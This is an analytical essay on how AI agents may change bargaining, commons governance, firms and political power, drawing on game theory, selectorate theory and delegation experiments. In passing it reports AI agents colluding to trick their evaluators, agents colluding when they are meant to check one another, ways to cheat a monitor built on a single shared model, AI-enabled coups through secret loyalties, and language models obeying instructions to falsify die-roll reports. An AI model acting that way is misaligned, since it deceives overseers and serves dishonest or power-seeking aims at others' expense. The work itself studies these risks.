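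People make similar conditional commitments without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the examples of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer known to cooperate only with other cooperative lawyers, and of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If one shop charges $500 and makes this promise, a rival that cuts its price to $450 wins no customers, because the first shop's price falls too. Both shops can therefore keep charging the monopoly price. Some conditional promises cannot both be kept, such as when two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50.

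A commitment to readable code is only as credible as the evidence that this code is what actually runs. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on a large neural network, which is much harder to interpret than Ann's two lines of code.

### Exclusion, rigid errors and threats

Ann's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that such a program defects even against a copy with a harmless comment added. If a large company's agents worked this way, a small supplier with different software would lose the business however honest it was.

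Other programs respond to their opponent's behaviour instead of its text. One described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates outright with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and then all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 against it, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, likens the method to tit for tat, the strategy of the conditional rowers in the boat. The method is harder to use with three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times in ten, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially.

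Programs can also search for proofs about each other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If they can search through long enough proofs, two suspicious programs cooperate with each other, while two trusting ones defect. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says roughly that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A proof that the two suspicious programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists. Likewise, a proof that the two trusting programs defect would make them defect, so that proof exists too.

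Critch and colleagues suggest that this matters for human institutions too, since one company can read another's bylaws. Few bylaws are precise enough for such proofs, but the result is a reason not to judge a set of rules by how friendly it looks. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) were the first to work out what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one, with a proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

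Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their experiments, giving programs more information increased both the level of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the level that emerged as successful programs spread. They treat this as a danger because the cooperating players represent AI agents that collude when they should be checking one another's work.

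Commitment also makes threats more effective. Suppose Ann publishes her program first and cannot change it. Her program defects 60 per cent of the time if Ben's always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. Ben gets nothing when he cooperates and Ann defects, so a program that always cooperates gets him 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average. Any other program gets him at most 1, so he chooses to cooperate, and Ann gets 4.2. If both publish such threats at the same time, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Tennenholtz's result covers unequal bargains like this one as well as fair ones, so readable programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee that it will be fair.

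### Organisations run by code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single computer controls. Members usually vote with tokens they can buy and sell, and the programs carry out the decision. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites ConstitutionDAO as a success. It raised over $40 million in days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, and when it lost the auction, contributors could get their money back through its program without trusting a treasurer.

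However, automatic enforcement has not spread decision rights widely. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each held more than 5 per cent of a proposal's votes controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Participation averaged about 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations.

The programs also carry out decisions that most members would oppose. In April 2022 an anonymous attacker used a loan lasting a few seconds to gain a majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency. The attacker then approved a transfer of its funds, and Beanstalk lost $182 million. In 2024 a large holder of tokens in Compound, a lending service, won a vote to move some of its reserves into a vault under the holder's control. In both cases the code worked as written. If nobody can alter the code, any mistakes in it are also permanent.

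AI agents could vote on behalf of members who don't vote themselves. Suppose one person owns 4 per cent of the tokens and only the owners of another 3 per cent usually vote. This person wins every vote now, but would lose that control if agents voted on behalf of the owners of the other 93 per cent. Agents would make no difference where one person owns 60 per cent of the tokens. Agents could also concentrate power in a new way if most members used the same company's agent and accepted its recommendations.

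### Bargaining over fumes and buildings

Many disputes are between people who have no contract and belong to no common organisation. Fumes from a delivery truck harm people who live along its route, but the haulier does not pay for the harm. Economists call this an externality. Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the haulier and the residents could agree on a deal that made them all better off, without a regulator deciding for them. In practice, finding everyone affected and negotiating with them costs far too much.

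In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that AI agents bargain on people's behalf. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma would ask a high fee for any diesel truck to use their street. The haulier's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour, while a neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth would pay nothing. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, would use similar bargains to settle disputes about noise, smoking and new buildings. Many decisions would move from planning boards to the people affected. The state would still define rights, enforce contracts and ban anything too dangerous to put a price on, such as releasing a pathogen.

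Suppose a resident has the right to keep trucks out. A truck's visit costs her between $0 and $100 and is worth between $0 and $100 to the haulier. Each knows their own figure and thinks every figure in the range is equally likely for the other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no method of bargaining can then guarantee a deal every time both could gain, as long as either may refuse to take part and nobody puts in money from outside.

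The reason is that each side gains by misstating what the visit costs or is worth to them. Suppose both name a price and, if the haulier's is higher, they make a deal at the midpoint. If the visit costs the resident $45, her best strategy is to ask for $55. If it is worth $60 to the haulier, his best strategy is to offer about $48. They make no deal, although both would have gained at a price of $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other method does better on average in this example. Yet this method produces a deal only if the visit is worth at least $25 more to the haulier than it costs the resident.

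As a result, 28 per cent of visits go ahead when 50 per cent should. The deals that fail are those that would have produced the least benefit, so the two sides still get 84 per cent of the possible benefit. Getting all of it would take an outside subsidy of about $17 per negotiation, which is as much as the average benefit. This limits Krier's proposal but does not defeat it, since many residents today get nothing.

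Faster agents would not remove the limit, because the theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no time or effort. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that when delay leaves the parties worse off and they agree quickly, the remaining waste comes from private information rather than from the bargaining process. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, regards private information as a basic obstacle to many kinds of agreement, from mergers to international treaties.

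The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the theorem can fail when the parties bargain over a quantity that can vary continuously. Bargaining over how many hours a day trucks may use a street might therefore work better than bargaining over whether to construct a building.

AI might also make some information less private. Residents who suffer most from fumes have a reason to prove it, perhaps with medical records. Once they do, the haulier will assume that the others suffer less, so those with the next-worst symptoms have a reason to prove theirs, and so on. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, programs can reveal information on condition that doing so does not leave their users worse off, which makes new efficient outcomes possible. But records can't show how much someone values a quiet evening, and people may not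 want to hand over medical records to get a fair price for clean air.

### Holdouts and starting rights

Bargains also get harder when many people have to agree. Suppose a developer needs the consent of all 100 homeowners on a street. Even if each is 99 per cent likely to accept an offer, the chance that they all accept is only 37 per cent. And a homeowner who knows that the developer can't go ahead without her has a reason to demand more.

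Krier suggests that homeowners form a club to bargain with a developer. Each privately enters the least they would accept, software turns the entries into a single offer, and everybody gets the same price. He argues that members should enter their true minimums because exaggerating cannot raise their own payment, but the member with the highest minimum can raise hers. If 99 owners would accept $10,000 and one would accept $30,000, the common price has to be $30,000, so that owner sets it. If she thinks the developer would pay $50,000 each, she may gain by entering $45,000.

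Krier's second remedy is to charge people a regular fee proportional to the price they claim. At 1 per cent a year, someone who blocked a project by claiming that their house was worth $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but people who really would not move for less would also have to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would no longer apply, because it is about bargains that people are free to refuse. They mention earlier research showing that bargaining can be efficient without a subsidy if some people can expect to lose by it. The fee therefore relies on some of the compulsion that Krier wanted to avoid.

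The result also depends on who has which rights to begin with. Suppose a factory would save $2,000 a year by polluting a poor farmer's stream. If the farmer has the right to clean water, she might refuse to sell it for less than $5,000. If the factory has the right to pollute, she might be able to pay only $500 to stop it. The stream is clean in the first case and dirty in the second, though only the starting right differs. Krier accepts this and calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one, which existing law and democratic politics should settle. He also suggests vouchers so that poor people can afford good agents, but a good agent would not give the farmer the extra $1,500 she would need to match the factory's savings.

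For some externalities, bargaining would fail even if it cost nothing. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI, which reduces the wages people can spend on every firm's products. Each firm gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. The firms could promise one another to automate less, but none of them can check how much work another has automated, so q is close to zero. Having more powerful AI agents negotiate would not change this.

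### Governing a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Software could do much of the work that some of these principles require.

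| Ostrom's principle | What software could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Check permits and track boats | Decide who belongs |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Forecast fish stocks and suggest limits | Explain what a limit would do to their lives |
| Users help to change the rules | Translate, summarise and count votes | Take part |
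| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Do nearly all of the watching | Choose and dismiss whoever runs the system |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Apply a scale of fines | Judge excuses |
| Cheap ways of settling disputes | Gather evidence and propose a settlement | Accept the result as fair |
| Government respects the users' right to organise | Prepare legal papers | Win and defend that right |
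| Small groups work within larger ones | Pass data between levels | Agree which level decides |

Graduated penalties are especially useful when a monitor raises false alarms, because a small fine for a wrongly reported first offence does not end a valuable relationship. Although software gives decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) clear membership, complete records and automatic enforcement, members cast only about one in 16 of the votes available to them.

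The effects of monitoring also depend on who owns the system. If the villages by the lake own the cameras, the information stays with the people who fish there, but if a company owns them, it will know more about the lake than the villagers do, and they may be unable to replace it. Villagers may also lose something when they no longer have to watch each other, because people who patrol a lake together meet their neighbours, hear why someone broke a rule and argue about whether the rule is fair. Comparing similar fisheries with and without automated monitoring could test whether people then care less about the rules or attend fewer meetings.

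### Trust when the partner is a machine

Many business relationships depend on favours that no court would enforce. A baker sends extra bread when a café runs out, and the café pays early when the baker is short of cash. Economists call an understanding like this a relational contract. It lasts as long as each side values the future relationship more than what it could gain by letting the other down.

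AI could end such a relationship by making it easier to replace. Suppose the café and the baker each get 3 from their arrangement and would get only 1 from dealing with strangers. If AI agents make strangers more reliable, raising that 1 to 2, no amount of monitoring can sustain the old arrangement when T is 5 and δ is 0.6. The better alternative leaves each with 2 instead of 3. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy made a similar point in 1994 about formal measures of performance, which can be good enough to undermine an informal understanding but not good enough to replace it. If AI makes strangers almost as good as old partners, however, the loss is small, and people without connections gain a lot.

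People also keep promises for reasons other than future profit, such as affection or shame. These reasons may matter less if the baker deals with the café's AI agent. The agent could be considerate if its developer trained it to be, but an update or a new instruction from the café could quickly change that. The baker therefore has to trust the people who control the agent. An agent's record with thousands of other suppliers may be better evidence of how it will behave than one person's reputation is for that person, but only while the agent stays the same.

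*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that human negotiators rely on norms and can usually correct misunderstandings, while AI agents carry out their objectives exactly as defined. For example, if a dozen agents ask for a licence to the same work at once, the owner's agent may assume that demand is high and raise the price, and deals that would have benefited everyone may then fall through. This overstates the difference for agents built on language models, which can ask what the other side meant and suggest a change to the contract. But there is still a risk that many agents will respond to one another's requests too quickly.

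*The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) is more optimistic about machines as partners. In Williamson's theory, hierarchies exist partly because people have limited foresight. AI relaxes this limit, so Davidson expects less hierarchy and more planning by contract, though not necessarily better planning. An AI system could simulate many possible futures and write a clause for each. Twenty uncertainties that could each go either way produce about a million combinations, which a computer could cover but a lawyer could not. Such a contract still would not have helped the owners of Hart's power plant, because nobody had listed ash as an uncertainty.

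Davidson also claims that delegating to a machine should not create the usual conflict of interest between a boss and an employee, because machines are not opportunistic. He does list other costs, including programming errors, the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge and a poor fit when conditions change. But the claim about opportunism is hard to defend. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that worked together to trick the system evaluating them. And an agent with no interests of its own could still steer its user towards whatever benefits its supplier.

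### Making agents better at cooperating

Researchers in cooperative AI try to build systems that help people and machines cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues divide the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating with them and making commitments, and add institutions that support all three. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, which negotiate contracts and then carry them out. The agents bargain over several resources at once because two parties who need different things can both gain from a trade, whereas when they split a single dollar, one can gain only if the other gets less.

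Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, agents may come into conflict, or they may collude against everybody else. A remedy for one failure can make another worse. For instance, if agents can read each other's code, they will find it easier to coordinate and keep agreements, but also to form a cartel.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that agents built on a few similar models may all fail at once, like the shopping agents that overrate the same product. If every monitor on the lake runs on one model, anyone who discovers what that model overlooks can cheat every time without being caught.

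## Arguments about political power when rulers need fewer people

People who patrol a lake or guard a parliament can refuse an order, and machines that replace them may not. Several writers think this could change who holds political power. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments have shared power partly because they needed large numbers of people as soldiers, taxpayers, officials and workers.
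2. AI, together with robots, will be able to do most of that work.
3. People whom a government no longer needs lose much of their power to bargain with it.
4. Institutions that rest on this bargaining power, such as elections and free schools, will therefore weaken.

Governments may also share power out of habit, respect for the law or a belief in equality, and these reasons might be enough on their own to keep them doing so.

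### Why rulers share power

In selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing a country's leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues argue in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* that leaders with a small coalition concentrate on private rewards for their supporters, while leaders with a large one put more emphasis on effective public policy.

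Suppose a leader has $1 billion, enough to pay for hospitals worth $500 to every resident. If she needs 1,000 supporters, she can give them $1 million each instead. If she needs 10 million, each would get only $100 and would prefer the hospitals. Cash is the better choice whenever she needs fewer than 2 million supporters, because each then gets more than $500. A large selectorate, the pool of people from which a leader can draw supporters, also keeps a small coalition loyal. If a challenger would pick his 1,000 supporters at random from 10 million people, anyone who defects to him has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked.

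In a dictatorship, AI that replaces officers and officials directly shrinks the coalition a ruler needs. In a democracy, election law sets that coalition at about half the voters, and automating the ministries doesn't change this. Voters would keep their legal power, which is a serious objection to the argument. But an election removes a leader only if soldiers and officials stop obeying her. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If machines did such jobs, enforcing election law would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

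Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson consider an elite deciding whether to let everyone else vote. As Ben Garfinkel explains in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, they think elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from its policies or more to fear from a revolt. An elite that fears a revolt could promise to spend more on the poor, but it would not have to keep the promise once the threat had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson see extending the vote as a way to commit to that spending, because voters can keep demanding it later.

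Suppose democracy would cost an elite $20 billion a year in taxes, while resisting it would cost $30 billion in soldiers' pay, strikes and damaged factories. The elite would accept democracy because it is cheaper. If machines could run the factories and put down protests, so that resistance cost only $5 billion, the elite would resist instead.

### Garfinkel's valley of democracy

Garfinkel argues that industrialisation changed both sides of this comparison. A car factory is harder to confiscate and divide than farmland, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gain when taxes pay for schools, because they need educated workers. Meanwhile, workers crowded into cities where they could organise, and governments armed millions of them as soldiers.

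Automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance achieve nothing if nobody needs workers or soldiers. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, since a large class living on welfare payments might vote for much more redistribution. Garfinkel therefore suggests that we live in a period between industrialisation and widespread automation when conditions happen to suit democracy.

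Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years and that democracy has been common for only about 200. He put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, though he does not want the number taken too seriously. One reader replied that Garfinkel had not counted how often social trends reverse after lasting two centuries. Some have lasted much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. The 5,000-year record is also weak evidence about rich countries, because almost all the societies in it were farming societies.

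Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a similar historical argument and thinks the decline is already visible. But Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found in data up to that time that the proportion of countries that were democracies was at or near a record high, and that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) found that democracies that backslid between 1920 and 2019 survived more often than they broke down, and that economic development helped to protect them. The latter two studies are good evidence against a collapse soon. They are much weaker evidence about an automated economy, because nearly all the rich democracies in the data needed educated workers, so nobody can tell whether wealth or the need for workers protected them.

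### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Some governments get rich from oil and so need little work from their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI able to do most human work would put governments and companies everywhere in a similar position. Companies would stop hiring beginners, then lay off increasingly senior staff. Powerful people would have less reason to pay for anyone's education or living standards, because their income would no longer depend on other people's work. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine adds that existing powers would become more effective and harder to dislodge. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago said that powerful people would have a strong incentive not to care about ordinary people, but would not necessarily stop caring.

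A government threatened by revolution can give people more of what they want or suppress the freedoms that help them organise. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, under this threat, governments with income that required little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to do the reverse.

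Other researchers dispute the evidence on oil. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back as far as 1800 and found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed the data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the money. AI income goes to companies first, so a government would have to own those companies or tax them heavily before it resembled an oil state.

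Oil states also treat their citizens very differently. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens free schooling and health care but no way to vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do more to preserve a country's existing institutions than to push every country towards dictatorship, which would be good news for democracies that grow rich from AI.

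The Gulf states also show that the third premise needs correcting, because useful people have bargaining power only if they are hard to replace and free to stop working. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, yet they have almost no political rights, because the government can send them home and recruit others. AI could therefore weaken workers' bargaining power long before it did all their work, just by being available as a replacement.

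In an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compared AI to coal and oil because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. But oil brings in so much money partly because its supply is limited. If several companies sell similar AI at close to what it costs to run, most of the gains will go to their customers, and no one will have an income as large as oil's to hoard. The comparison works much better if one company gets far ahead.

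The income could also be shared. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list social wealth funds and universal dividends among the proposals for doing this, without endorsing them. Sharing would become easier as the economy grew. If the owners' income rose from $100 billion to $1,000 billion, a payment of $20 billion would fall from a fifth of their income to a fiftieth. Resisting would still cost less, at $5 billion, but even slightly generous owners might choose to pay. The result would then depend more on the owners' character and less on whether anyone could force them to share.

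*Token Taxes* recommends passing a tax on AI early, while governments still have a reason to share the proceeds. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 its governor roughly halved it, even though the residents who lost money could vote. A dividend is more secure if the people who receive it keep some way to enforce it.

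### Myerson on office work and local government

Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned with the people who run large organisations. He distinguishes networkers, who could work from home during the pandemic, from caretakers, who had to go out because their jobs involved looking after something in a particular place. Networkers include many of the well-paid people who guide decisions in companies and government departments. They receive digital information, apply what they know and send more to others. AI can learn to do this from records of experts at work.

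Motors replaced muscle power in the nineteenth century, while the telegraph and other electrical inventions made mental work more useful by carrying information quickly over long distances. Large organisations then needed many more educated people, and Myerson thinks the resulting literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI, by contrast, replaces mental work, so it could push people back into caretaking jobs and leave fewer people directing larger organisations, which would concentrate decision rights first and political power later.

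Myerson's mechanism requires less capable AI than Garfinkel's, because it works even if robots never become good at physical jobs. But the damage would then be less complete, because a government that still needs soldiers, police officers, nurses and electricians, who are all caretakers in his sense, can't ignore them. His forecast of larger organisations is also uncertain. Klein and Wieczorek, for instance, expect AI to break up firms in industries where knowledge changes quickly.

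Myerson wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. In earlier work on federalism, he argued that elected local governments let politicians earn a reputation for governing well, which gives voters credible alternatives to national leaders. Caretakers would also naturally exercise power through local government, since they look after local things. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education. Without a subsidy, people may invest less in their own skills, and children in places that lost most of their jobs could grow up without seeing adults in work they might do themselves.

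*AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) also argues that local communities should make more of the decisions about AI. Its model is the Grange, an organisation of American farmers whose members helped persuade several states to regulate railway charges in the 1870s. Towns today can bargain with data centre companies because the companies need land, electricity and planning permission. But if one town asks for too much, a company can go to another, so towns may have to organise together as the farmers did.

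### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. They think people keep governments and economies roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. For example, workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, so businesses profit from making what workers want.

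Governments depend on people for taxes, for security and for making and applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce all three kinds of dependence. A country that insists on human officers may fall behind rivals that don't, and a ministry that checks everything its AI does will be slower and more expensive to run. A tax office might first use AI to answer letters, then to decide appeals and finally to draft the tax code. Each step might save money and please taxpayers, but the minister could end up signing laws that nobody understands.

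The process could also reinforce itself, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money persuading governments and the public to allow more replacement. In a milder version, people become richer but lose their influence over how society develops. In the extreme version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use those resources more profitably. Rulers also lose control, unlike in the intelligence curse, where the owners of AI stay in charge.

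Kulveit and colleagues think that rulers' dependence on people may matter more than voting, and say that its importance is hard to see because it has never been absent. Pensioners are a good reason to doubt this, because they do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. A defender could reply that workers support pensions because they expect to retire one day. Separating the two explanations would require finding a large group that votes but that workers neither love nor expect to join.

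*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence, when mass unemployment would probably interrupt that progress. In Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that disruption often brings popular resistance, so change is unlikely to be steady. This objection is strongest early on, while people can still strike and vote, and weaker if each step is popular, as in the tax office.

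Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, governments will still need officials. But the argument about lost leverage requires only that governments need far fewer of them, because a hundred well-paid officials are much easier to keep loyal than a million.

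Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This is a problem for Myerson and for *Token Taxes*, because a tax on AI pays for schools and benefits but also makes the government more dependent on AI for its income. Giving citizens shares in AI companies and taxing their income from those shares might keep the government more reliant on its citizens for revenue.

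### Tools for citizens

AI also gives citizens new tools. Krier proposes that they use agents to bargain. A residents' group could also have an agent read every contract its council signs and flag any that went to a councillor's relatives.

AI could also help people organise. A protest is a kind of stag hunt, because joining is safe if 100,000 people come and dangerous if only 1,000 do. An AI agent that collected reliable promises to attend would help a great deal. But a government could flood the network with false promises, or use its own AI to find the organisers first. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) points out that leaders who fear revolution may restrict free assembly and the press to make organising harder. Better organisation also does not restore the power of strikes, because even a perfectly coordinated strike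 achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes nearly the opposite danger, that AI could change transaction costs too fast for a slow government to keep up. It places liberal democracy in a narrow corridor between despotism and anarchy, which a country could leave on either side. Selectorate theory allows for such uncertainty. Smith (2023) found that the direction of institutional change depends on whether the masses or the elites are the greater threat to a leader, and that institutions are highly volatile when both are threats.

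### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider a small group deliberately taking power. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

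Such AI could help plotters by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Its developers could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally until the plotters needed it. Senior people in a company or government might also have the most capable AI to themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might seize control of an automated army by hacking it.

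Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The plot has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of officers needed to two, that chance rises to 81 per cent. But automation could also make a coup harder than it is now if the army's AI reliably refused illegal orders, since no one could bribe or frighten it. The danger depends on who writes and checks the AI's instructions.

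| | Lost leverage | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | Owners of AI and governments that tax them | Perhaps no human being | A small group or one person |
| Whether anyone has to plan it | No, though some people gain from it | No | Yes |
| What AI must be able to do | Most of the work people are paid for | Most work, including advising and deciding | Outperform experts at skills used to seize power |
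| Effect of AI that obeys its owners | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it | Makes it easier |

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing advanced AI with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. However, rival owners will check one another only in some circumstances. Suppose plotters have a 20 per cent chance of corrupting any one supplier's AI. If the army can act only when the systems of three independent suppliers agree, the chance of corrupting all three is under 1 per cent. But if any one system could seize control alone, the chance of corrupting at least one is 49 per cent. Governments should therefore buy from several companies and also make sure the systems can block one another. Rival companies might still fail to check one another if they prefer sharing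 power to fighting over it.

### From large firms to political influence

Power could also shift without a change of government if large companies gained more influence over it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model predicts larger and more centralised firms, describe three ways this might happen, including lobbying. Suppose a law would be worth $300 million to an industry and a campaign for it would cost $5 million. If the industry has three equal firms, each gains $100 million from the law, so any of them would pay for the campaign alone. If it has 300, each gains only $1 million and waits for the others to pay. Concentration thus solves the industry's cooperation problem, even when the law would harm other people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised groups more closely than those of average citizens.

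Companies whose AI finds and summarises the news for millions of people can also affect what those people know about politics, even without lobbying anyone. AI could affect politics more slowly through education. Educated people take more part in politics, so if AI makes studying seem less worthwhile, fewer people may acquire the skills to hold a government to account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this effect through education as an open empirical question, and they think whether centralisation harms politics depends mostly on how accountable the powerful are.

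*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and given the industry a stronger interest in influencing its regulators. But data centres are also hard to move once built, so voters can tax them more easily than software. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, that makes them more like farmland than like a factory whose owner can threaten to leave. Their owners have more to fear from democracy and therefore more reason to spend money on controlling it.

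In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the AI industry with American railways in the late nineteenth century. Building the railways took 2.24 per cent of national income a year between 1870 and 1890, and he cites an estimate that AI data centres will take 3.63 per cent. The railway age made a few industrialists very rich, and they used some of their wealth to gain political power, sometimes through bribery. Decades later, reformers won the secret ballot and other measures that gave voters more say.

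This history suggests that concentrated wealth does not have to become permanent political power. Voters are already reacting to AI companies. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* describes growing disenchantment with Silicon Valley in the American midterm elections of November 2026. But the reformers of the railway age lived in a country that needed its farmers, miners and factory workers, so their success does not show what voters could achieve if their work were no longer needed.

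### Which premises can be tested

| Claim | How to test it | What would still be conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Governments shared power because they needed people | Compare when countries raised mass armies or began to tax wages with when they extended the vote and schooling | Whether the original reason is what keeps these institutions going |
| AI can do the state's work | Count the people an office or army unit needs for the same work each year | Whether the machines would stay loyal in a war or revolt |
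| People who are not needed lose influence | See whether policy follows majority opinion less closely as state income shifts from wages to AI profits | What happens when almost nobody's work is needed |
| The loss would be permanent | No direct test until it has happened | Nearly all of it |

Researchers can already use oil discoveries to test the claim that citizens lose political influence when rulers need them less. The timing of a giant discovery depends partly on luck, so researchers can compare what a government does before and after one with what governments do in similar countries that found no giant field. They should measure spending on citizens separately from citizens' ability to remove their leaders, because Saudi Arabia would score high on the first and low on the second. Even a good study would not show what happens when rulers no longer need people to carry out their orders,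 because the richest oil states still employ soldiers, police officers and clerks, many of them from abroad, who can refuse.

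## Experiments with people who work, bargain and deliberate through AI

Researchers can test on a small scale how often people refuse a bad order and whether machines refuse less often. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. In one of their studies, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. When told to report a six every time, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 98 per cent of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79 per cent. In this task and a similar one about paying tax, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat outright.

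If 20 managers told their assistants to falsify figures, human assistants would, at those rates, carry out five to eight of the orders, while software that obeyed 95 per cent would carry out 19. This gives some support to the fear that replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes a check on their rulers, though refusing an order about a die roll takes far less courage than refusing to storm a parliament.

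The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates of obedience are a poor guide to today's agents. Instructions could also change those rates. Cheating fell the most when the user's message ended with a line forbidding false reports of die rolls. With a general reminder about honesty and fairness, three of the four models still cheated more than half the time.

### Vague instructions and honest people

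Delegation also affected what people asked for. In two other studies by Köbis and colleagues, about 1,400 people either reported ten die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

| Who reported the rolls | People who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
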